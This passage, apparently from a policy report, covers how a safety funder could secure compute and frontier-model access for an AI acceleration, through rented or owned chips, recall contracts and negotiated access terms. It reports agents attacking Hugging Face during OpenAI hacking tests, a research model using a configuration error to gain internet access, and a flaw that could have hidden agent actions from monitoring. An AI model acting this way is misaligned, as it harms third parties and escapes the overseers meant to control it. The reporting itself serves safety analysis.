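| Recall contract | A yearly fee | An agreed number of chips | After the agreed notice, perhaps a month | A supplier that breaks the contract |
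| Shared pool | Its share of a cluster | Several times its share, for a short time | Hours or days | Other members who need the chips at the same time |
| Public machine with emergency priority | Little or nothing | Whatever share the government grants | Days or weeks | Ministers, or other users with urgent work |

Cloud providers routinely sell reserved capacity. Recall contracts for safety work are mostly still ideas, and so are plans to give safety work priority on public machines in an emergency. All five ways of holding compute still require access to a model to run on it.

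### What an owned cluster costs

The H100 is an older chip, but its prices are easy to find. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from the chip-rental company Spheron, lists a single card at $25,000–35,000 in July 2026, without the server. If each card costs $30,000 and its share of servers, networking and storage costs another $10,000, a cluster of 1,000 cards costs $40 million.

Running costs are a rougher assumption. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip and $180 per kilowatt each month, power and hosting cost about $3,000 per chip per year. Staff, repairs and insurance add another $1,500 per chip, bringing the cluster's total to $4.5 million a year. If tenants rent the chips 80% of the time at $2.74 an hour, the cluster earns $19.2 million a year. At $1.70, the low point of October 2025, it earns $11.9 million.

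The next table shows the rent minus running costs and the chips' yearly loss of value, assuming the chips lose the same amount of value each year until they are worthless.

| Useful life | Loss of value per year | Yearly result at $2.74 an hour | Yearly result at $1.70 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13.3 million | +$1.4 million | −$5.9 million |
| 4 years | $10 million | +$4.7 million | −$2.6 million |
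| 5 years | $8 million | +$6.7 million | −$0.6 million |

The reserve pays for itself at the October 2026 rent, but at the rent of a year earlier it loses money over any of these lifetimes. Chips have recently held their value well. Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% higher than they would be if chips lost value evenly over six years. But before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall a lot as newer chips arrived, and that could still happen if there is a long surplus.

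The table leaves out what the $40 million could earn elsewhere. A funder that expected its AI shares to double in three years would give up an expected gain of $40 million by selling them to buy chips, which is more than twice the worst three-year loss in the table. Owning chips is therefore expensive for the donors who are most optimistic about AI investments.

SemiAnalysis finds that H100s can still be the cheapest choice for training, and they would suit the experiments that agents run, such as retraining small models. A funder might prefer newer chips because SemiAnalysis finds them best for running large models, but it could instead buy access to the models that run the agents from an AI company. Income from a newer cluster is also harder to predict. EconoTimes put the B200's rent at $9.52 an hour in late November, while Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised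 price of $5.45 for the newest generation that month, though this group includes some much cheaper chips.

### What the right of recall costs

An owner cannot simply take chips back from its tenants. Most chip rentals run for at least six months, and suppliers prefer a year or more. If the owner rents out 1,000 chips on one-year contracts that end at evenly spaced times, half the chips come back during a six-month crunch time. Because they come back gradually, the owner gets only a quarter of the chip-hours it would have had if all 1,000 had been available from the start.

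An owner who wants to get the chips back quickly has to find tenants who accept interruptions, and these tenants will want a discount. If the discount is 20%, the owner loses $3.8 million a year in rent. In return, it can recall 4.38 million chip-hours over six months, so each chip-hour costs $0.88 for every year of waiting. After three years, the owner has given up about $2.60 for each chip-hour it can recall, which is nearly the full hourly rent in October 2026, and it still has to pay the running costs.

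The right to recall chips from tenants is worth paying for only as insurance against chips being unavailable. If rents rise to $10, an owner with short-term tenants can charge $10 and use the money to rent the same amount of compute elsewhere, unless nobody will sell to it. An owner whose tenants have long fixed-price contracts can't raise the rent or take back the chips.

A funder could also buy the right to recall chips that a cloud company owns. The fee would have to cover at least the discount the company gives its other customers, so $3.8 million a year for 1,000 chips is a reasonable starting point. That is about a sixth of the $24 million it would cost to rent the chips all year and leave them idle.

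The fee should be much higher if the contract also fixes the rent. Suppose the funder may take the chips for six months at $2.74 an hour, and each year there is a 10% chance that it does so when the market price is $10. The supplier would then lose $7.26 an hour, or $31.8 million over the six months. That loss averages $3.2 million a year, which raises the fee to about $7 million. A funder that already owns AI shares may have enough protection against high prices, in which case it could save money by agreeing to pay the market rent.

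A fixed rent also gives the supplier a reason to break the contract. If another customer offers $10, the supplier gains $31.8 million by refusing the funder, so a penalty of $5 million would not stop it. The funder should choose a supplier that can afford to pay a large penalty, and set the penalty above the most it can imagine the supplier gaining by breaking the contract. Even then, the supplier might pay the penalty and leave the funder without the chips it needs.

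Reserved capacity suits a funder that knows when it will need the chips. Amazon's cloud division sells prepaid blocks of chip time. IntuitionLabs found that the price of these blocks rose from $5.19 per H100-hour in August 2026 to $5.97 in October, while the on-demand price was $6.88. Six months on 1,000 chips would cost $26.1 million at the October price, if Amazon had that many to sell. The funder would lose most of that money if the acceleration began a year later than expected.

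### A pool that allows bursts

A group of organisations can also share a cluster. In July 2023, Gajewski and Conrad (2023) invited start-ups to buy one together and divide its use in proportion to what each had paid for. A start-up that could afford 128 chips for a month could instead use 512 for a week, and software would give idle chips to any member who wanted them. Members could leave with a month or two's notice. Gajewski and Conrad would put the cluster in a separate company so that a financial mistake wouldn't ruin the members.

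Pools work well when members need chips at different times. Ten safety organisations with 100 chips each could give any one of them 1,000 for a short period. But in an acceleration, all ten would need chips in the same week, and each would get only its own 100. Gajewski and Conrad suggest keeping 10% of the capacity spare, which raises the price by 10% and would give each organisation just ten more chips. A pool helps researchers prepare in ordinary times, but it is a poor reserve unless some members agree to give up their share during an acceleration. Those members would probably want the same discount as any other tenant who accepts interruptions.

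### Voltage Park

The closest precedent for an owned reserve is Voltage Park, a subsidiary of the Navigation Fund. Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, set up the fund as a non-profit whose causes include safe AI. In 2023, Voltage Park bought 24,000 H100s for about $500 million. Dunya News' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* describes plans for clusters in Texas, Virginia and Washington, with any profit going to the fund. Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reports that the company thought the market for computing power was "broken" and wanted to rent out chips on more flexible terms.

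*More Cloud GPUs on the Way* reports that Voltage Park offered chips to start-ups and researchers for $1.89 an hour when its rivals had more customers than they could serve. Rented out 80% of the time at that price, 24,000 chips would bring in about $318 million a year before running costs. A non-profit can finance chips on this scale, and renting them out can recover much of the cost.

In January 2026, Voltage Park merged with the software company Lightning AI and took its name. Voltage Park announced that the combined company owned more than 36,000 chips and had annual recurring revenue of over $500 million. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Voltage Park, values the combined company at more than $2.5 billion. ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that the fund had given Voltage Park $900 million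 and kept a significant stake after the merger.

The fund may have done well financially, but it now holds shares in a business that has other owners and many paying customers. Voltage Park announced the merger without mentioning any right for the fund to take chips back. A funder that wants to follow this example should include a right of recall in its first grant and make it binding on any later owner. A right to 10% of 36,000 chips would provide nearly 16 million chip-hours over six months. Other investors would pay less for a company with this obligation, and would probably press the funder to give up the right.

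Renting out chips can also speed up AI development. The chief executive of Reflection AI, which builds AI models, welcomed the merger as important for frontier research. A safety funder that copied the plan would have to decide which customers to serve, and turning away AI developers would lower its income.

### Smaller clusters for safety research

Safety researchers have had much smaller clusters of their own. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios* records a three-year grant of $1,443,540 from Open Philanthropy for a cluster to be used by Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The yearly amount, about $481,000, would rent 20 H100s around the clock at the October 2026 price. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has also offered safety researchers free time on a cluster. Such clusters support ordinary research but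 are far too small to serve as a reserve for a surge.

The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, can give researchers access to compute as well as money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the fund at more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, with £50,000 to £1 million for most projects. The full amount could rent about 1,500 H100s for a year, but the fund doesn't plan to spend it all on chip time because it also supports economists, cognitive scientists and others whose work may need few chips. OpenAI says that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, and it presents its grant as support for other kinds of research.

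### Should a non-profit run a data centre?

*Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a charity that would raise billions of dollars to buy the latest chips and give researchers time on them. Academics and non-profits would apply to use the chips for work on AI safety, ethics or science. Donors could choose a research area for part of their gift. The charity would also slow frontier AI slightly by using chips that leading developers could otherwise have bought.

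One reader asked why the same organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and judge research proposals. Researchers might prefer money, which they could spend with any cloud company or on something other than compute. Another reader answered that chip time might be underpriced now. If AI systems learn to do valuable research, an hour on a chip will be worth far more, which will benefit a charity that owns chips but not one with ordinary credits.

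The proposer conceded that running a data centre probably involved too much overhead. The proposer had originally wanted to run one to make sure that compute would be available and to take chips away from leading developers, not just from other cloud customers. The effect on developers would be small. A cluster of 24,000 GB300s draws about 50 megawatts, 2.5% of what Anthropic agreed to buy from AMD alone, and chipmakers may respond to extra demand by making more chips. A charity that rented out its chips in ordinary times, as Cotra suggests, would keep even fewer from developers.

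Availability is a better reason for a charity to run its own data centre, but it can secure chips without doing so. It could sign a recall contract, or buy chips and pay an experienced company to operate them. Either way, it would depend on another company in an emergency, but a charity with its own data centre also depends on its landlord, power supplier and a small technical staff.

### Public machines

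Governments already own computers that safety researchers can use. Britain's largest AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It belongs to the AI Research Resource, a national network that the government plans to expand twentyfold by 2030. When the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the network.

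If the institute used all of Isambard-AI for six months, it would get about 24 million chip-hours. That is a twentieth of what $1 billion would buy at $2 an hour, and scientists who study medicine, climate and other fields would have to stop their work. A tenth of the machine would be much easier to obtain but would provide only 2.4 million chip-hours, about half as many as a private cluster of 1,000 chips would provide.

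The American counterpart is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot programme that pools computing time from government and companies. The National Science Foundation, which leads it, announced that Voltage Park would contribute one million H100-hours for fields including science, engineering, health and climate. This is generous for university researchers, but Voltage Park's original 24,000 chips could have supplied it in less than two days. Safety researchers also have to compete with every other field for this time.

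In March 2020, the US government, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which offered scientists free supercomputer time to study the virus. A 2021 federal report proposed a permanent version called the National Strategic Computing Reserve. A government could make a similar arrangement for AI safety by agreeing in advance which projects would move to the front of the queue and how much of each machine they would get. The pandemic was easy to recognise and few computer owners objected to helping, but officials might argue for months about whether an AI acceleration had begun.

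### Emergency powers over private chips

A government with too few machines could use private ones. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders that promote national defence and fill them first. The Act covers services as well as goods, so an order for chip time would probably qualify. It also counts emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as national defence. Patching power grid software clearly fits this definition, but alignment research fits less well, and a company could challenge an order for it in court.

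The original Act of 1950 also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so a plan that relies on them could fail. A charity would need the government to place a priority order for its work or authorise it to place one.

British ministers can go further. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can issue emergency regulations that let the state requisition property, with or without compensation. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then issue new ones. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and must threaten serious damage, for example to human welfare. A major cyberattack could easily meet this test, but a forecast of dangerous AI might not. Britain also has only a small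 share of the world's AI chips.

A government could use the same powers to take chips from a private reserve. A cloud company that has to fill a government order first may be unable to honour its recall contract, and the American Act protects companies from damages if obeying an order makes them breach a contract. The government might want the chips for military work or to help a favoured AI company. A funder could reduce this risk by holding capacity in several countries, or by persuading officials beforehand that its cyber defence and biodefence projects deserve priority.

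## Getting to use the best models

A funder that has secured chips still needs a model to run on them, and the companies that build the most capable models usually don't release the parameters. The access gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best model that outsiders may use.

A large gap in model quality can make money and chips almost worthless for research, because small differences in reliability add up over a long project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has 50 steps and every one must succeed. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the project in 61% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in only 0.5%. A funder with enough chips could run the weaker model 190 times and expect about one success, but somebody would have to find it among the failures, so more compute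 makes up for a weaker model only when checking the results takes little work.

### Open sale or a secretive leader

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra compared two situations. In the first, several companies have models of similar quality. A company that held back its best model would lose customers to its rivals, so outsiders can buy nearly the best model in existence. The second comes from *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario published in 2025, in which the leading company, OpenBrain, is so far ahead that it keeps its best systems for itself and sells products only slightly better than its competitors'. A funder in that world could buy the best model on the market and still be far behind OpenBrain.

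Which situation applies depends largely on the size of a company's lead. A company with rivals close behind can hardly afford secrecy, because it would lose sales while its investors wait for earnings. A company far ahead can afford it more easily, especially if investors' money covers its costs. It also has more to gain, since its internal AI researchers might take it to superintelligence before anyone else. It could not easily tell investors this to reassure them, because the news would leak. Anthropic would find it particularly hard to stop selling, because it now has public shareholders and owes its suppliers $70 billion within a year.

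Cotra bets that the best models will be openly for sale at the start of crunch time. The leading companies seem to have no lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. OpenAI once had a clear lead, but a few years later, by 2025, it was hard to say which company was ahead.

An acceleration could turn a small lead into a large one, so she is much less sure about what follows. Suppose two companies follow the same path a month apart, and the length of the tasks their models can complete doubles every four months. The leader's models can then always handle tasks 19% longer than the follower's. If progress becomes ten times faster for both, a one-month lead equals ten months of progress at the old rate, and the leader's models can handle tasks 5.7 times as long as the follower's.

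This calculation assumes that the companies learn nothing from each other. In practice, staff change jobs and rivals study each other's products, which keeps leads small. If the leader stops selling its best model, rivals can't study it, which could widen the lead.

### Restrictions and pauses in 2026

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that access began with a very limited group of testers focused on cyber defence, who came through Google's Fairwind programme for governments and trusted partners. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams and forbids them to resell or share their access. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports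 that Google opened the model to paying developers and subscribers two weeks later.

Competition may help explain why the restriction ended so soon. Argon matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a composite of several benchmarks at 60% of the cost per task, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google therefore had no obvious lead to protect and good reason to attract customers. One release is weak evidence, but it fits Cotra's expectation of open sale.

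Companies can also withdraw a model because it is dangerous. In July 2026, during tests of OpenAI models' hacking skills, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model behind the attack as an internal research prototype not intended for release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off access even for its own researchers. Outside investigators could read records of what the model had done but could not run new experiments on it.

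In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after another of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), which offers AI-written summaries of a report in The Verge, lists training, evaluation and tool-use inference among the activities that stopped. Agents use tools to run code and experiments, so a similar pause would halt most of the work a reserve is meant to support.

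The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and "internal inference" on 1 October. The word "internal" suggests that the pause mainly affected OpenAI's staff and anyone working alongside them, and that customers could still use models already on sale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access during the pause. If outside researchers work in the same environments, their agents may be unable to read papers online or use chips elsewhere.

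More interruptions are likely. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An 11-day pause would be only 3% of a twelve-month crunch time, but OpenAI could not have known at the start how long its pause would last. A funder relying on one company would have had to decide whether to wait or move its projects to another model.

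Some restrictions apply only to certain uses, like the limits that kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Fable 5. But a safety restriction can also help a funder that prepares for it. Google gave cyber defenders access to Argon first, so a funder whose defence teams had already passed Google's vetting could have started using it two weeks before ordinary customers.

### Five forms of access

A funder could get access to frontier models in several ways, which differ in how close the models are to a company's best and how much work the access allows.

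| Form of access | Models it usually reaches | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Released models | Large amounts of routine work | The company can raise prices, limit volume or block subjects |
| Researcher programme | Released models, sometimes internal ones | Projects agreed with the company | The company chooses the people and topics |
| Early access | Models that are about to be released | Testing and urgent defensive work | Few teams qualify, and they may not share access |
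| Staff working inside the company | Internal models and records | Research on material that cannot leave the company | Few people can take part, and the company may review what they publish |
| Weights on outside chips | Any version the company agrees to provide | Large amounts of work on the holder's own chips | The company must trust the holder's security |

Ordinary paid use is the easiest to arrange and would probably account for most of a reserve's spending. It doesn't help if the leading company keeps its best models internal, because customers can buy only what a company has released. Companies have given outsiders access to internal models on a small scale. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models before the Hugging Face attack and showed it non-public evidence about the risks of AI agents. METR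 gave each company a private report, and the company then approved what non-public evidence METR could publish. However, this access was for judging the models' risks, not for months of research on other problems.

Running a company's model on outside chips would suit a funder that owns a cluster or can recall one. Anyone who stole the model's weights (its parameters) could run it without the company's safeguards, so the company would want strict terms. It might encrypt the weights and keep the keys, forbid copies, vet the staff and inspect the building. Large cloud companies already run some closed models in their own data centres, so a funder could use one of these companies as a trusted host instead of meeting the terms itself.

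The chips must also suit the model, and old H100s might run a new model slowly and expensively. The funder could ask the company to test each new model on the cluster, since finding a problem during crunch time would waste some of the most valuable weeks.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk worked at METR, as did Cotra by then. Ryan Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to safely use AI systems that people cannot trust. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, and published their report on 26 August.

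OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days, and later for two more stays, for a total of six days. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. By the third stay, they also had a broader set of 1,196 records. The second and third stays led them to expand and revise the report substantially. If the visit had ended after two days as planned, they would have relied mostly on the smaller set.

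The agreement covered seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had proposed a day earlier in a post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several important subjects, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

Most records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis. OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth about $400,000 over the six days, but did not pay them. It also had to give them a version without the filters that normally block work on hacking, because they had interfered with the analysis. The model was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on it. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that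 it had sometimes misled them, and they found many ordinary mistakes in its work.

At first, the team could process up to 40 million tokens a minute. OpenAI raised this limit to 180 million for the second stay and 400 million for the third. Spending a $1 billion reserve on Argon over six months, or $167 million a month, would use about 380 million tokens a minute at its introductory prices if they were all output ($10 per million), or 1.9 billion if they were all input ($2 per million). The funder would need roughly the capacity OpenAI provided for two days, or several times as much, continuously for those six months.

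OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the visit. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the team's private report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also say they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

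A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, with a law to make companies comply if necessary. Such a law could help after an accident, but a funder that wants to use a frontier model for its own research would still need the company's agreement.

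The visit shows that a willing company can open internal records to outsiders within weeks. OpenAI had a strong reason to cooperate, since its agents had just attacked another company. The outsiders were also ready to start. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November for work on AI control and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. During a wider acceleration, hundreds of researchers might ask for access at once, and OpenAI could not give each the attention it gave these three. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and repeatedly asked for new data.

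A more routine pilot review of OpenAI's internal system by METR and Redwood was also useful. According to The Straits Times, the two organisations announced in October that the review had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

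### What an advance agreement should settle

A funder could negotiate most of these terms before an emergency. The following list is a proposal based on the problems that arose in 2026.

| Term | What to agree | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The best model the company's own researchers use, or one no more than a few weeks older | The latest released model may be far behind |
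| Notice | A deadline for starting access after a request | OpenAI and the investigators settled their terms only after the attack |
| Volume | A guaranteed number of tokens a minute for several months | Normal limits may be far too low |
| Price | A maximum price or a discount on the public one | Google planned to double Argon's prices after 30 November |
| Permitted research | Approved subjects and exemptions from filters | Filters can block cyber defence or safety research |
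| Confidentiality | What the holder must keep secret, and for how long | The company may fear that its methods will leak |
| Right to publish | What the company may remove, and how quickly it must decide | A company might delay or weaken criticism |
| Grounds for suspension | Which events allow a stop, who decides, and when access resumes | A vague safety clause could excuse any refusal |

The model version may be the hardest term to enforce, because an outsider may not know which models exist. Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores regularly, perhaps every three months, even if they have no new product. A funder could compare these scores with those of the model it is using. Companies that want to hide their progress from rivals would probably prefer to show the scores privately to an auditor. Because a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model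 can manage a long research project, the agreement should also let the auditor ask which models the company's own researchers use.

A company should be able to suspend outsiders' access to a model that has just broken out of its test environment, but it should not be able to cite safety while its own staff keep using the model for ordinary research. One solution is to allow a suspension only while the company applies the same restriction to comparable internal work. OpenAI's closure of the Hugging Face model would have met this condition, since its own researchers lost access too, and the September pause probably would have. During a long suspension, the company could offer outsiders the same volume of access to its next-best model.

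The agreement also has to cover chips. It must reserve capacity for the funder in the company's own data centres or, if the model runs elsewhere, allow the company to install it on the funder's reserved chips. In early June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so a promise that depends on spare capacity could easily fail.

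Companies may not sign. Cotra said they had some incentive to support a plan to use AI labour for society's defences, but might prefer to build up their own power or make products that people want to pay for. A funder would be in the best position to negotiate while several companies compete for customers. It could offer them guaranteed revenue, a share of the research results and a way to show regulators that they support outside safety work. Once one company is far ahead, it may not want any of these.

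A signed contract might still fail. A fine would not deter a company that expected to gain enormous power from secrecy, and a government could forbid the company to share the model. A funder could reduce the risk of a company breaking its promise by signing with several companies. If two companies each had an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that both would is 9%. But one government order or one type of accident could affect both, so the real chance would be higher.

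### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model avoids many of these problems. Once a funder has downloaded it, the developer cannot take it back, raise the price or block a line of research. Researchers can also study its internal workings and retrain it, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. The main drawback is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4.

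Other measures suggest the gap may be larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If this applied to Epoch's index, the real average would be close to eight months. The post also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the companies that host open models run them badly.

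These comparisons include only closed models that outsiders can test, so they leave out the best models inside companies. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, anyone using the open-weight model is seven months behind the company's researchers.

At the pace of 2026, a four-month lag is an inconvenience for most research, but it could be much worse in an acceleration. Suppose progress becomes ten times faster and open-weight developers follow the same path as the leader, still four months behind. Four months into the acceleration, the gap equals 40 months of progress at the old pace. A researcher 40 months behind in May 2026 would have been using the models of January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out.

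Open-weight developers might do better or worse than this. To stay within the same 8 points of the leader, they would have to cut their lag from four months to about 12 days. That would require much faster research, and they might not have enough chips or good enough AI researchers. If they kept their old pace, they would be 58 months of ordinary progress behind after six months of the acceleration. If the leader kept its latest model private, catching up would be harder because they could no longer learn from using it.

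The delay also uses up crunch time. Suppose an open-weight model becomes capable of good safety research four months after the best closed model does. A funder that relied on open models would have eight months left in a twelve-month crunch time, or two months in a six-month one. By the time the funder could start, the leading developer's systems might already be creating problems that the open-weight model could not help to solve.

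The fallback is strongest for tasks that do not need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an earlier version of GLM, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models. A weaker model can evidently help a defender in an emergency, but it might fail against a better attacker.

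The abilities that make open models useful in cyber defence may also lead to restrictions on them. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could, for about $1,000 each, build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Developers or governments worried about such abilities may stop the release of stronger open-weight models. This would not affect copies already downloaded, so a funder should save the best available model, check that it runs on the reserved chips and replace it when a better one appears.

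The funder should also test each saved model on the work it plans to buy. Some pipelines may work nearly as well with an open-weight model as with a closed one, and the funder could move those pipelines to its own chips as soon as a company suspended access. It could then use its limited access to frontier models for projects on which the open-weight model had failed.

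## Compute and AI labour set aside inside the AI companies

AI companies already have the chips and the best models, so their reserve would mostly be a promise to move compute and AI labour to safety work. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The company planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute, much as a funder would spend a reserve during crunch time.

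Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was always far below 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but senior executives routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

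Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the company later rehired. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the beginning. Either way, the team had to persuade executives every quarter to give it compute that they had other uses for.

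Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account.

In the summer of 2024, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that OpenAI told them it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research "over multiple years". Altman then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

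Altman's post is partly consistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI therefore never promised the whole 20% to the Superalignment team. However, it had dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, and had described its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate. Altman's phrase "safety efforts" could include both, so OpenAI could meet the target with much less work on aligning superintelligence.

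### How much compute is 20%?

The promise also didn't specify how much compute OpenAI had to provide or when. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could refuse nearly every request until 2026 and still keep its promise by July 2027.

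Many people also missed the words "secured to date". In 2023, the South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and neither the senators' question nor Altman's post mentioned the cutoff. The cutoff matters because AI companies' compute grows quickly.

The table uses invented figures to show how much the base can matter. A company has 100,000 chips when it makes its promise and 1 million equally powerful chips three years later. Of the million, 500,000 serve customers, 100,000 run models for the company's own staff, and 400,000 are used for training and experiments.

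| What the 20% refers to | Chips for safety after three years | Share of all current chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held at the date of the promise, 20% every year | 20,000 | 2% |
| The same chips, 5% a year for four years | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| All current chips | 200,000 | 20% |
| Current inference, for customers and staff | 120,000 | 12% |
| Current inference for staff only | 20,000 | 2% |

The largest of these amounts is 40 times the smallest. With a fixed base, the safety share also shrinks as the company grows, which is the opposite of what a reserve for an acceleration needs. Inference for staff, in the last row, includes the AI labour that does research. If this inference grows quickly during crunch time, 20% of it could become a very large amount of safety work.

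### What the companies offered in 2026

By October 2025, no major AI company had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labour during crunch time, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026). OpenAI's 2023 promise was not such a commitment, because it concerned a stock of compute from that year.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures, including how the company divides its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, while AI-driven research used about 12%.

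The 6% figure covers a single week and is not a commitment to any future share. It is a percentage of the chips used for research and development, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research and development used 60% of Anthropic's chips, for instance, safety work would have used 3.6% of the total. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down.

OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026). The percentage matches the 2023 promise, but this compute is used to watch AI systems at work. Monitoring can catch an agent that misbehaves today, but researchers may not learn from it how to align a more capable one.

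### A hundred workers out of 100,000

Cotra thinks that if the AI companies' plan to use AI for safety work fails, the most likely reason is that they will never move much AI labour to that work. She told 80,000 Hours that a company might have AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and assign only 100 of them to safety. That would be four times the size of the Superalignment team at its end, but only 0.1% of the company's AI labour. A 6% share would be equivalent to 6,000 people, and a 20% share to 20,000.

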